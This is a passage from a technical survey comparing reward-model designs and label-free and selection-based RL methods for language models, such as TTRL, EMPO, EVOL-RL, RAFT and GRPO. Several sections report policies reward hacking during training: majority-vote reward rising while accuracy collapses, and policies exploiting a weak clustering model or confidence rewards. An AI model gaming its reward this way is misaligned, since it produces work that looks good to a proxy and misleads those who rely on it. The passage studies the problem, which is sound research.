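With $\zeta = 1$, the probability of a tie is 46% when two scores are equal and 10% when they differ by three points. Training on pairs that people called equal therefore pulls their scores together. Earlier methods set the size of each level by hand. Llama 2, for instance, tested an extra margin of 3 points for "significantly better" and none for "negligibly better". Learned thresholds need a penalty on their size, because once the model classifies every training pair correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all scores and thresholds together.

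The best version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, averaged 84.3% on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 80.2% for the strongest hand-set method. Across six combinations of three base models and two datasets, it had the highest average in three on RewardBench and in four on a second benchmark.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that the ordinal model made 35% fewer errors than a model trained with plain Bradley-Terry. When it did prefer the wrong response, it scored that response an average of 0.5 points above the right one, compared with 3.8 points for the Bradley-Terry model. Part of this drop may be a change of scale, since the penalty on the thresholds also discourages large scores. Dividing all of a model's scores by eight would shrink the gap by about as much without reducing the number of errors, and GRPO would cancel the rescaling when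 it normalised the rewards.

They also tested whether a developer could get the same benefit by fitting thresholds to a finished reward model. This is relevant to reward clustering, which is also applied after training. On 448 held-out comparisons with seven levels, joint training predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time, while the three finished models managed 16.1%, 12.9% and 10.9%. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, so these baselines look badly fitted, and the comparison is weak evidence of what careful adjustment after training could achieve.

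Ordinal reward models apply their thresholds to the gap between two responses' scores, and each response keeps its own continuous score. With $\zeta = 1$ and scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the first response ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first doesn't tie with the third. The model therefore doesn't assign levels to individual responses, and GRPO on its scores would still reward small gaps. Viswanathan and colleagues overlook this difference when they describe ordinal reward models as structurally identical to discretised ones. The threshold $\zeta$ could still be used to set $\Delta$, which would then be based on thousands of human judgments instead of 13 prompts. Afsharrad and colleagues trained no policies, so the effect of their reward models on reward hacking is unknown.

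*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (ICLR 2026) describes a reward model that is better suited to clustering because it gives each response a probability distribution over discrete quality levels. A developer could reward the most likely level and use the distribution instead of dropout to measure uncertainty. Rewarding the distribution's average would bring back a continuous score and the original problem.

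### Sorting by reward quantile

Sorting responses into reward levels is older than reward clustering. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used levels to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text:

1. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and a scorer rates them.
2. The developer sorts all the rated text by score and divides it into $K$ groups of equal size, five in the main experiments.
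3. The model trains on text from every group, with a special token at the start that identifies the group and a KL penalty that keeps it near the original.
4. The developer asks for new text with the token for the highest group, adds it to the pool and repeats.

Users then always get responses that begin from the highest group's token. Bad examples are useful because the model learns them under a token that is never used to respond to users. If the first round worked perfectly and the penalty had no effect, the top token would produce the best fifth of the original model's output, with a proxy win rate of 90% and a KL divergence of $\ln 5$, about 1.6.

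Quark reduced the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 continuations from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, and its text stayed more fluent. However, the same toxicity scorer provided the training reward and measured these results. On prompts like those used in training, human raters judged Quark and PPO less toxic equally often, in 12% of comparisons each. On a separate set of creative-writing prompts, they judged Quark less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO in 8%.

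Dividing responses into groups of equal size doesn't solve the problem of ties. If every response in the pool were equally good, Quark would still sort them into five levels and teach the model to prefer the top level. Sorting responses to different prompts together also requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which a toxicity scorer roughly provides but a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't.

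A later method uses the quantile itself as the reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), sample responses from the reference model for each prompt and replace a score with the share of those responses that score no higher. This is the percentile $u$ from the analysis of best-of-N. Because $u$ is uniform for any continuous scores, the normalising sum in the optimal policy, which is normally impossible to compute, has an exact value:

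$$Z = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

The policy can therefore learn from one response at a time, by minimising

$$\Big(u - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the top-ranked response should become 10 times as likely as before, one at the 77th percentile should stay about as likely, and a median one should become a fifteenth as likely. Unlike DPO, QRPO gives each response a fixed target, and Matrenok and colleagues argue that this prevents probability from drifting to responses outside the data.

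On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests passed, QRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, and fine-tuning on correct solutions alone lowered the average to 18.8%. In conversation, policies trained with QRPO showed less bias towards long answers than those trained with DPO.

Quantiles remove the reward model's scale but make oversensitivity worse. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the quantile rewards still spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two responses chosen at random differ by 1/3 on average. Clustering the scores first would let equivalent responses share a quantile. The exact formula for $Z$ would no longer apply, but Matrenok and colleagues give another calculation for rewards that take only a few values.

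## Clustering answers by meaning and rewarding agreement

Reward clustering still needs a reward model's scores to tell which responses are equivalent. For questions with a definite answer, a developer can compare the answers directly. If a model attempts a mathematics problem many times and most attempts end in the same number, that number is more likely to be right than one that appears once. Since 2025, researchers have used this agreement as the reward in reinforcement learning, which then needs neither a reward model nor an answer key.

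### Majority votes and meaning clusters

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without using its answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy generates 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. Every response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
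4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 responses.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, replace the vote with a graded reward. Their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), sorts the $G$ responses to a question into clusters with the same meaning. A response in cluster $c$ gets the cluster's share of the group as its reward:

$$r = p(c) = \frac{|c|}{G}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

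The second quantity, $H$, is the semantic entropy. It is zero when all the responses mean the same thing and high when they have many different meanings. EMPO skips questions with very high entropy, because the model's answers to them are unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, because further training would only add overconfidence. It uses GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward $p(c)$ raises the chance that two random responses agree, which only approximates minimising the entropy.

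To build the clusters, EMPO compares each response with one member of every existing cluster. The response joins the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none matches. For mathematics, simple rules can check whether two final answers are equal. For questions in fields such as physics and economics, the researchers used a 1.5B-parameter language model to judge whether two answers were equivalent. This raised the training time of a 7B model from 12.4 to 14.6 hours.

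### One question the vote gets right and one it gets wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. On a second question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and each of five other wrong answers 5% of the time. The table shows how often a vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

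| Responses in the vote | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 8 | 71% | 30% |
| 64 | over 99% | 8% |

A larger vote finds the model's favourite answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

Training then makes the favourite more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply the formula for the optimal KL-regularised policy to the majority-vote reward. If the majority answer has probability $p$, a full round of training against that vote changes it to

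$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The next table uses $\beta = 1$ and assumes that the vote always picks the most common answer.

| Rounds | First question: right answer | Second question: favourite wrong answer | Second question: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 69% | 17% |
| 2 | 83% | 86% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 94% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% | 1% |

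He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always giving the initial majority answer, provided the majority never changes and training keeps making it more likely. Real updates go only part of the way in each round, so reaching that point takes longer. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. Measuring it from the original model would stop training at the first round's values, but these would still be above 99.9% with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

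EMPO behaves exactly like majority voting on the first question. In a large group its rewards are 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, but GRPO's normalisation turns both pairs into advantages of +1.22 and −0.82. On the second question EMPO penalises the right answer less because that answer's cluster is the second largest. Its advantage is −0.03, compared with −0.90 under majority voting. The most common wrong answer gets +0.90, so it still eventually dominates.

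Filtering by entropy doesn't solve this. The first question has a semantic entropy of 1.75 and the second 1.47, so any upper limit low enough to drop the second would also drop the first.

### How much the models gained

The table gives accuracy before and after training. The last column gives accuracy after GRPO training on the same questions using the correct answers, where Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison. MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

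| Method and model | Test | Before | After | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | |
| TTRL, Llama-3.1-8B | average of four tests | 26.8 | 35.0 | |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | average of five mathematics tests | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
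| EMPO, Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

These are large gains for training without labels, but the starting scores understate what the models could already do. Showing Qwen2.5-7B five worked examples raised its MMLU-Pro score from 32.1 to 46.8 without any training. Zhang and colleagues also measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.8 on MATH before training, using a different prompt and always taking the most likely next word. If the two test sets are comparable, a better prompt alone might supply about half of TTRL's gain on MATH-500. TTRL also cut a 1.5B model's responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems from 2,339 tokens to 624, so some of the gain may have come from the model learning to stop and state its answer.

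Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL worked on AIME 2024 even though the first votes were right on only 37% of the questions. They attribute this to "lucky hits", in which the majority answer is wrong but the other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. As a result, 92% of the individual rewards were right. That is only about five percentage points better than giving every response a 0, which would have been about 87% accurate because the untrained model was right about 13% of the time. Whenever the vote is wrong, TTRL also rewards only wrong responses and gives any correct ones a 0.

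A better explanation is that training on one problem helps with others. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on each of 25 problems separately, with a reward for confidence instead of a vote. In 22 cases training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. But training it on any one of six problems where the reward favoured mostly wrong responses changed its answers to two unseen problems from wrong to right. In another run they used majority voting on 32 problems, nearly all with a wrong initial majority. The votes soon became wrong on every problem, yet scores on two mathematics competitions rose. This would also explain how TTRL can beat a majority vote of the original model, as Zuo and colleagues found, even though training on a single problem tends to reinforce its initial majority. Such gains probably come from general habits, such as finishing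 the solution and using the required format, since they can't come from learning the right answers to the training problems.

### Confident error and collapse

The improvement doesn't last if training continues on a large set of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first this worked as well as training on correct answers, but then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the same pattern that Gao et al. found with learned reward models. Adjusting the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training with majority voting took longer to collapse than training with several rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words. Those rewards drove the model towards very short or repetitive text.

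The number of problems turned out to matter more than these settings. With the same 600 training steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more all ended in reward hacking. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers. Problem $i$ has a preference

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

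where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is a tendency that all the problems share, such as a bias towards a particular number. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shared tendency affects each problem. With $N$ problems, each one gets only $1/N$ of the training, so its own preference settles slowly. The shared tendency gets a push from every problem at once. If it grows large enough before the individual preferences settle, the model gives the same answer to everything.

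With votes among three responses, a preference $p$ for one answer receives an average push of $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$. A small shared bias grows as long as the problems are undecided, with $p$ between 21% and 79%. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^*/F)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias and $F^* = 0.096$ is the largest push. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ as an illustration. If the model starts out 60% sure of its answers, collapse begins at about 660 problems. If it starts out 75% sure, it takes about 17,700.

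Ding confirmed the mechanism in a small Transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. The formula's predictions, made from the network before training, ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. A bonus for keeping answers varied across a batch stopped the drift towards one answer, but the network collapsed in another way and still lost accuracy.

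Without an answer key, a developer can't detect the collapse from the reward, which is higher than ever. He and colleagues propose timing the collapse as a low-compute test of how much a base model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. The test needs an answer key because they define collapse as the step where reward accuracy drops below 1%, although they describe it as needing no correct answers.

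### A weak clustering model

EMPO replaces a model that scores responses with one that compares them, and the comparisons can also be wrong. In early experiments outside mathematics, Zhang and colleagues clustered responses with DeBERTa, a 300-million-parameter language model. The clusters were poor, and reward hacking was frequent during training. Switching to the 1.5B model, which its developers had fine-tuned to check answers, solved the problem.

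Zhang and colleagues don't describe how the policy exploited DeBERTa, but it could obviously exploit errors in the clustering. If the clustering model tends to treat vague answers as equivalent, they form the largest cluster and earn the highest reward, so the policy learns to be vague. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging whether two answers match is easier than judging which is better, and this is surely true for short answers. The method therefore works best where it would also be easy to check responses against a known answer.

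The base model can also limit these methods. EMPO failed to converge on Llama 3 base models because their answers were too inconsistent to form useful clusters, although it did improve versions already trained to follow instructions. Sampling so many responses also takes a lot of computation. *SelectTTRL* (2026) points out that TTRL uses similar amounts of computation on every problem, including those the model already solves reliably.

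### Majority for selection, novelty for variation

Rewarding agreement makes responses more alike, which can lower the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, which is meant to prevent this. EVOL-RL still favours responses that match the majority answer, but among responses on the same side of the vote, it gives more credit to those with unusual reasoning.

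A text-embedding model turns each response's reasoning into a vector, so that similar reasoning gives similar vectors. The novelty of response $i$ is

$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac12\big(\bar s_i + m_i\big)$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the responses on its side of the vote and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest response on either side. The method rescales novelty on each side to run from 0 to 1, written $\tilde u_i$, and sets the reward to

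$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority}\\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Responses without a valid answer get −1. Majority responses get at least 0.5 and minority responses at most −0.5, so a majority response always scores higher than a minority one, however novel the minority response is. The method also adds a bonus for keeping the policy's word choices varied and loosens GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise a response's probability.

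The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 questions without the answers. The table gives the percentage chance of at least one right answer in one attempt and in 16 attempts.

| Test | Attempts | Untrained | TTRL | EMPO | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 67.4 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 16 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 19.0 |
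| AIME 2024 | 16 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 43.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 16 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 26.3 | 41.9 |

TTRL and EMPO raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right. EVOL-RL raised both. Averaged over two model sizes and three training sets, it beat TTRL by 5.3 points with one attempt and 11.8 points with 16.

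EVOL-RL also preserved more correct answers when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, the share of wrong-majority questions with at least one correct minority response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. In the second worked question, the correct 30% of responses would therefore disappear more slowly with EVOL-RL, leaving time for learning on other problems to change the vote.

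The novelty reward accounts for only part of the gain. Removing it from the MATH-500 run lowered the 16-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0. When the researchers trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 instead, removing the novelty reward lowered the score only from 40.9 to 35.6. Removing the bonus for varied word choice lowered the score to 31.4, slightly below the untrained model's.

The rescaling also has a weakness that reward clustering is meant to avoid. If all the responses to a question reach the same answer by nearly the same reasoning, the least typical one still gets a reward of 1 and the most typical one gets 0.5. GRPO then enlarges these differences into full-sized advantages. In that case, majority voting would leave the policy unchanged.

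### Questions with many good answers

Agreement is a poor guide when a question has several right answers. Suppose a policy always answers the Wimbledon question with one of the six correct names from the earlier example, giving Djokovic 40% of the time and each of the other five 12% of the time. Majority voting would give Djokovic an advantage of +1.22 and each of the other five −0.82, training the policy to stop naming those five. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies this setting and notes that most existing methods still rely on how often an answer appears.

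Open-ended writing has no final answer to count. He and colleagues observe that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting. EMPO's results don't cover such tasks, because its training questions had short reference answers and excluded proofs, and both of its tests outside mathematics were multiple-choice. A developer could still cluster stories or counselling replies by meaning, but the largest cluster would only show what the model usually writes. Rewarding that cluster would protect against a reward model that overrates a rare habit, such as opening with "Okay" in the example where 5% of replies do so, but it would also reinforce every cliché that most responses share.

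These tasks need some way other than agreement to identify the better responses, and grouping can then help to keep the responses varied. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to role-playing, where a model answers in character. The method splits the responses to a prompt into random pairs and asks an AI judge which response in each pair is better. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method discards pairs where its choice changes. A winning response gets a positive reward, reduced if it is longer than the shortest winner, and a losing response gets a negative one.

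They then add a diversity reward. An embedding model places a small group of responses in a space of meanings, and each response gets a larger reward the further it is from the group's centre. If the distances differ by less than a set threshold, every response in the group gets 0. The threshold avoids rewarding trivial differences, which EVOL-RL's rescaling can do.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Automatic judges scored how well the responses fitted the character's style and how good they were as basic answers. The last column gives the number of clusters of meaning among responses to the same prompt.

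| Training | Character style | Basic quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| GRPO with a numerical score | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Pairwise preference only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise preference and diversity | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Numerical score and diversity | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

Pairwise judgments account for nearly all of the improvement in style over GRPO. The diversity reward recovers some of the lost variety but lowers basic quality. The last row shows that variety is easy to produce if nothing restrains it, but every other trained model produced fewer clusters than the original. Cao and colleagues add the pairwise and diversity rewards together, so if diversity has a large enough weight, an unusual response that loses its comparisons can score higher than an ordinary one that wins. EVOL-RL prevents this by using separate reward ranges.

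### Near-duplicates in preference data

Repetition can also distort a reward model before anyone trains a policy on it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-copies of a response to the comparison data can change which response scores highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

This happens because standard Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, if it penalises large scores and compares every pair equally often. Suppose people rank three descriptions of Paris, one each about romance, art and food. The order is romance, art, food for 60% of them; art, food, romance for 30%; and food, romance, art for 10%. Romance then beats art 70% of the time and food 60% of the time, while art beats food 90% of the time.

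| Description | Average win rate | After adding a copy of the food description |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 65% | 63% |
| Art | 60% | 70% |
| Food | 25% | 33% |

Art easily beats the copy too, so it moves into first place. This can't happen if a single set of Bradley-Terry scores describes everyone's choices, because the response with the highest score then has the best win rate against any mix of opponents. It can happen only when people disagree, as they usually do about open-ended writing.

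The proposed remedy gives each response a weight $w$ that shrinks when similar responses are present. The weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to this response than to any other in the data. For example, if the possible responses form a square and the data contain three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response next to one of the outer corners leaves that corner and its neighbour with weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Together they count for 0.42, only slightly more than the corner did alone. Training then minimises

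$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

In the Paris example, the two food descriptions would share the weight of one description, and romance would still rank first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, adding a copy changes the learned scores as little as desired, provided the copy is close enough to the original.

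They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated annotators with different tastes. Under standard training, adding near-duplicates moved the highest average score from romance to art, while scores under the weighted version barely changed. They built this case to illustrate the problem and make no claim about how common it is in practice.

The same idea could help when a developer collects comparisons among many samples from one policy, since those samples often include near-copies. Majority voting does the opposite and counts every copy as evidence. That makes sense when the question is whether a number is correct and the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, but not when the question is which description people prefer. The weighting assumes that people value similar responses similarly, which may not hold when similarity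 is measured by distance between embeddings, because two sets of medical instructions that differ by the word "not" could count as near-copies.

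## Whether selection matches reinforcement learning on the same data

Fine-tuning on selected responses is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the simplicity is only useful if the model improves as much. A fair test gives both methods the same prompts and the same scorer. Two studies have done this with a verifier as the scorer. Selection nearly tied with GRPO in the first, from April 2025, but scored 8 to 11 points lower than reinforcement learning in the second, from October 2026.

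### A near tie in mathematics

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current policy generated four candidate responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier checked whether each was correct. RAFT fine-tuned the policy on the correct responses and discarded the rest. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with each method tuned separately.

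| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Each batch of candidates is used for several updates, so after the first update the policy is no longer the model that generated them. RAFT++ corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, and capping the ratio. Using the ratio without the cap did worse than plain RAFT.

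GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller one. Xiong and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so the result on the larger model is a tie, and the result on the smaller one may be too.

They also asked what makes GRPO better than Reinforce, the simplest policy gradient method, which raises the probability of every correct candidate and lowers that of every wrong one with equal weight. In tests on the Llama model, Reinforce improved most when it skipped problems on which all four candidates were wrong. Skipping problems on which all four were correct helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO skips both kinds of problem automatically, because candidates with equal rewards all get an advantage of zero. But a method that keeps only correct responses also skips problems with no correct candidate,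 so skipping them doesn't make GRPO better than selection.

A short calculation shows why those problems do harm. Let $g_c$ and $g_w$ be the average gradients of $\log\pi$ over correct and wrong responses, and $p$ the success rate. The gradient averages zero over all the policy's responses, because probabilities always sum to one, so

$$p\,g_c + (1-p)\,g_w = 0, \qquad -g_w = \frac{p}{1-p}\,g_c$$

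If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, training against a wrong candidate raises the probability of correct responses only 1/99 as much, on average, as training towards a correct one. The rest of the update is noise that depends on which wrong answers were sampled.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down at around iteration 100 and then fell behind. Its responses had lost variety much sooner, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on failures keeps a policy exploring. Chance can also reduce variety when a method trains only on successes. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions that the policy gives equally often. Four correct candidates will split evenly between the two only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise, RAFT makes the solution that appeared more often more likely, and the next batch is drawn from that changed policy. GRPO makes no update when all four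 candidates are correct. A looser cap on the ratio kept the Llama model's responses more varied and improved RAFT++ late in training.

### A clear gap on a counting task

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic problems with whole-number answers. One of the harder test problems is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median, which is 652.

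Chaudhry compared RFT and GRPO on three sets of problems: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the untrained model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 candidates per problem from the untrained model once, then fine-tuned it on all the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with 64 candidates sampled from the current policy. For each set, Chaudhry used the best of nine settings for RFT but a single recipe, adapted from earlier work, for GRPO.

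The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The first two result columns come from always taking the most likely next token, and the last two from random sampling. The untrained model scored 67.3 and 42.5.

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | RFT, sampled | GRPO, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 53.5 | 70.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 51.2 | 76.3 |

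GRPO leads by 8.4, 9.2 and 10.9 points in the first pair of columns, where RFT barely improves on the untrained model. RFT raises sampled accuracy, but a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, also raised sampled accuracy, to 60.3. RFT's gain could therefore come entirely from learning to finish and state an answer.

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training. Of the three leads, only the one on curated problems came from a registered comparison, and in that comparison GRPO had more candidates (19,200 against 14,016). Chaudhry added the other two comparisons, which used equal numbers of candidates, after seeing the test results. Since the three leads are similar, neither the extra candidates nor the late additions seem to explain them.

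GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, so one of Chaudhry's registered predictions was that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if trained only on problems that produce such groups. The prediction failed, and RFT scored 2.7 points lower on these curated problems than on the mixed set. Evaluating the same model on a different machine can change its score by up to 2.3 points, so curation may not have done harm, but it clearly didn't help.

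GRPO also produced longer responses, and more of them hit the length limit, which counted as failure. Even if every cut-off RFT response were counted as right and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On another set of harder problems, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's responses were cut off, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. When Chaudhry later doubled the limit for the curated pair, GRPO led by 11.5 points.

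Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the RFT models 23.3–29.7% and the GRPO models 40.7–58.0%. But GRPO did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems and the GRPO models 95.7–96.7%. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it had rarely solved before, which is also what selection is supposed to do.

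### Why the results differ

| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | about 860,000, mathematics | 73 or 100, synthetic counting |
| Model size | 7B and 3B | 4B, training only a small set of added weights |
| Candidates for selection | fresh in every iteration, 4 per problem | drawn once, 192 per problem |
| Tuning | every method | RFT only |
| Results | no spread across runs | three runs per setting |
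| Accuracy | average over 16 samples | most likely answer |

The measure of accuracy doesn't explain the disagreement. By Xiong and colleagues' measure, Chaudhry's gap would be even wider, at 17 to 25 points.

The most likely reason is fresh sampling. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

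Fine-tuning on correct responses follows the right-hand side, provided the responses come from the current policy. RFT with fresh samples is therefore a form of reinforcement learning. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. GRPO also rescales each problem's update, but Xiong and colleagues found that this made little difference. One would therefore expect RFT with fresh samples and GRPO to perform about equally well.

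The equation no longer holds when the candidates come from an older model. Chaudhry's RFT trains only on the untrained model's successes, so it misses solutions that a partly trained model would find. To test this, Chaudhry added a version of RFT with three rounds, each sampling 64 candidates per curated problem from the latest model. It scored 70.1, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The estimate is rough, because this version also trained on more responses and the gain is close to the variation between machines. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, and no one has run RFT that way on the counting task. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that doing so would recover much more than 30% of the gap.

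The mix of training examples probably also matters. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed problems but supplied only 7.5% of the responses that RFT kept (595 of 7,961). GRPO draws eight candidates whenever a problem comes up, and it stops learning from problems it has mastered. During training on the mixed set, the share of groups whose candidates all got the same reward rose from under 30% to between 61% and 70%. Xiong and colleagues draw four candidates per problem, which also keeps easy problems from dominating because no problem can add more than four examples to an iteration. Chaudhry suggests capping the correct responses kept per problem, as some developers already do, but did not test this. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) reports that RFT and other alternatives to reinforcement learning also could not make effective use of difficult instructions.

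Neither experiment isolates the value of learning from failures. In a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Chaudhry, training only on successes raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the chance of success over many attempts. Penalising only failures often matched GRPO. The lower chance of success over many attempts is consistent with the loss of variety in RAFT++. GroupDPO's contrastive losses also beat RFT.

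The methods in Xiong and colleagues' table may have performed similarly partly because easy improvement was available. Every method at least doubled the accuracy of the 7B model, which is known to do far better with a different prompt. If much of the gain came from learning to complete a solution in the required format, any reasonable method would have achieved it. On the counting task, however, rewarding format alone lowered accuracy on the most likely answer from 67.3 to 63.7, so a method had to improve the reasoning to do well.

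### Comparisons under a learned reward model

A verifier is hard to exploit on problems like these, so better optimisation usually means better answers. With a learned reward model, the method that optimises it best may also exploit its errors most. Fewer studies directly compare selection and reinforcement learning using learned reward models, and most of them are older.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, compared an iterated form of selection with PPO on LLaMA-7B. In each step, SuperHF samples a batch of candidates, typically 16, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it. The loss includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model:

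$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected responses. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF earned higher scores than PPO from a second reward model trained on different prompts. GPT-4's pairwise judgments also ranked it first of eight models, while both PPO models did badly.

This is weaker support for selection than it looks. The two reward models usually agreed, so they probably shared errors. GPT-4's preferences were also circular. The top-ranked model beat another model, which beat a third, which beat the top-ranked model. SuperHF also did badly when it started from the plain LLaMA model. Without the KL penalty, its responses became nearly identical even as the reward rose, so selection does not rule out reward hacking.

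A comparison from the following year favours reinforcement learning. *Back to Basics* (2024) tested RAFT against REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each of $G$ candidates with the average of the others:

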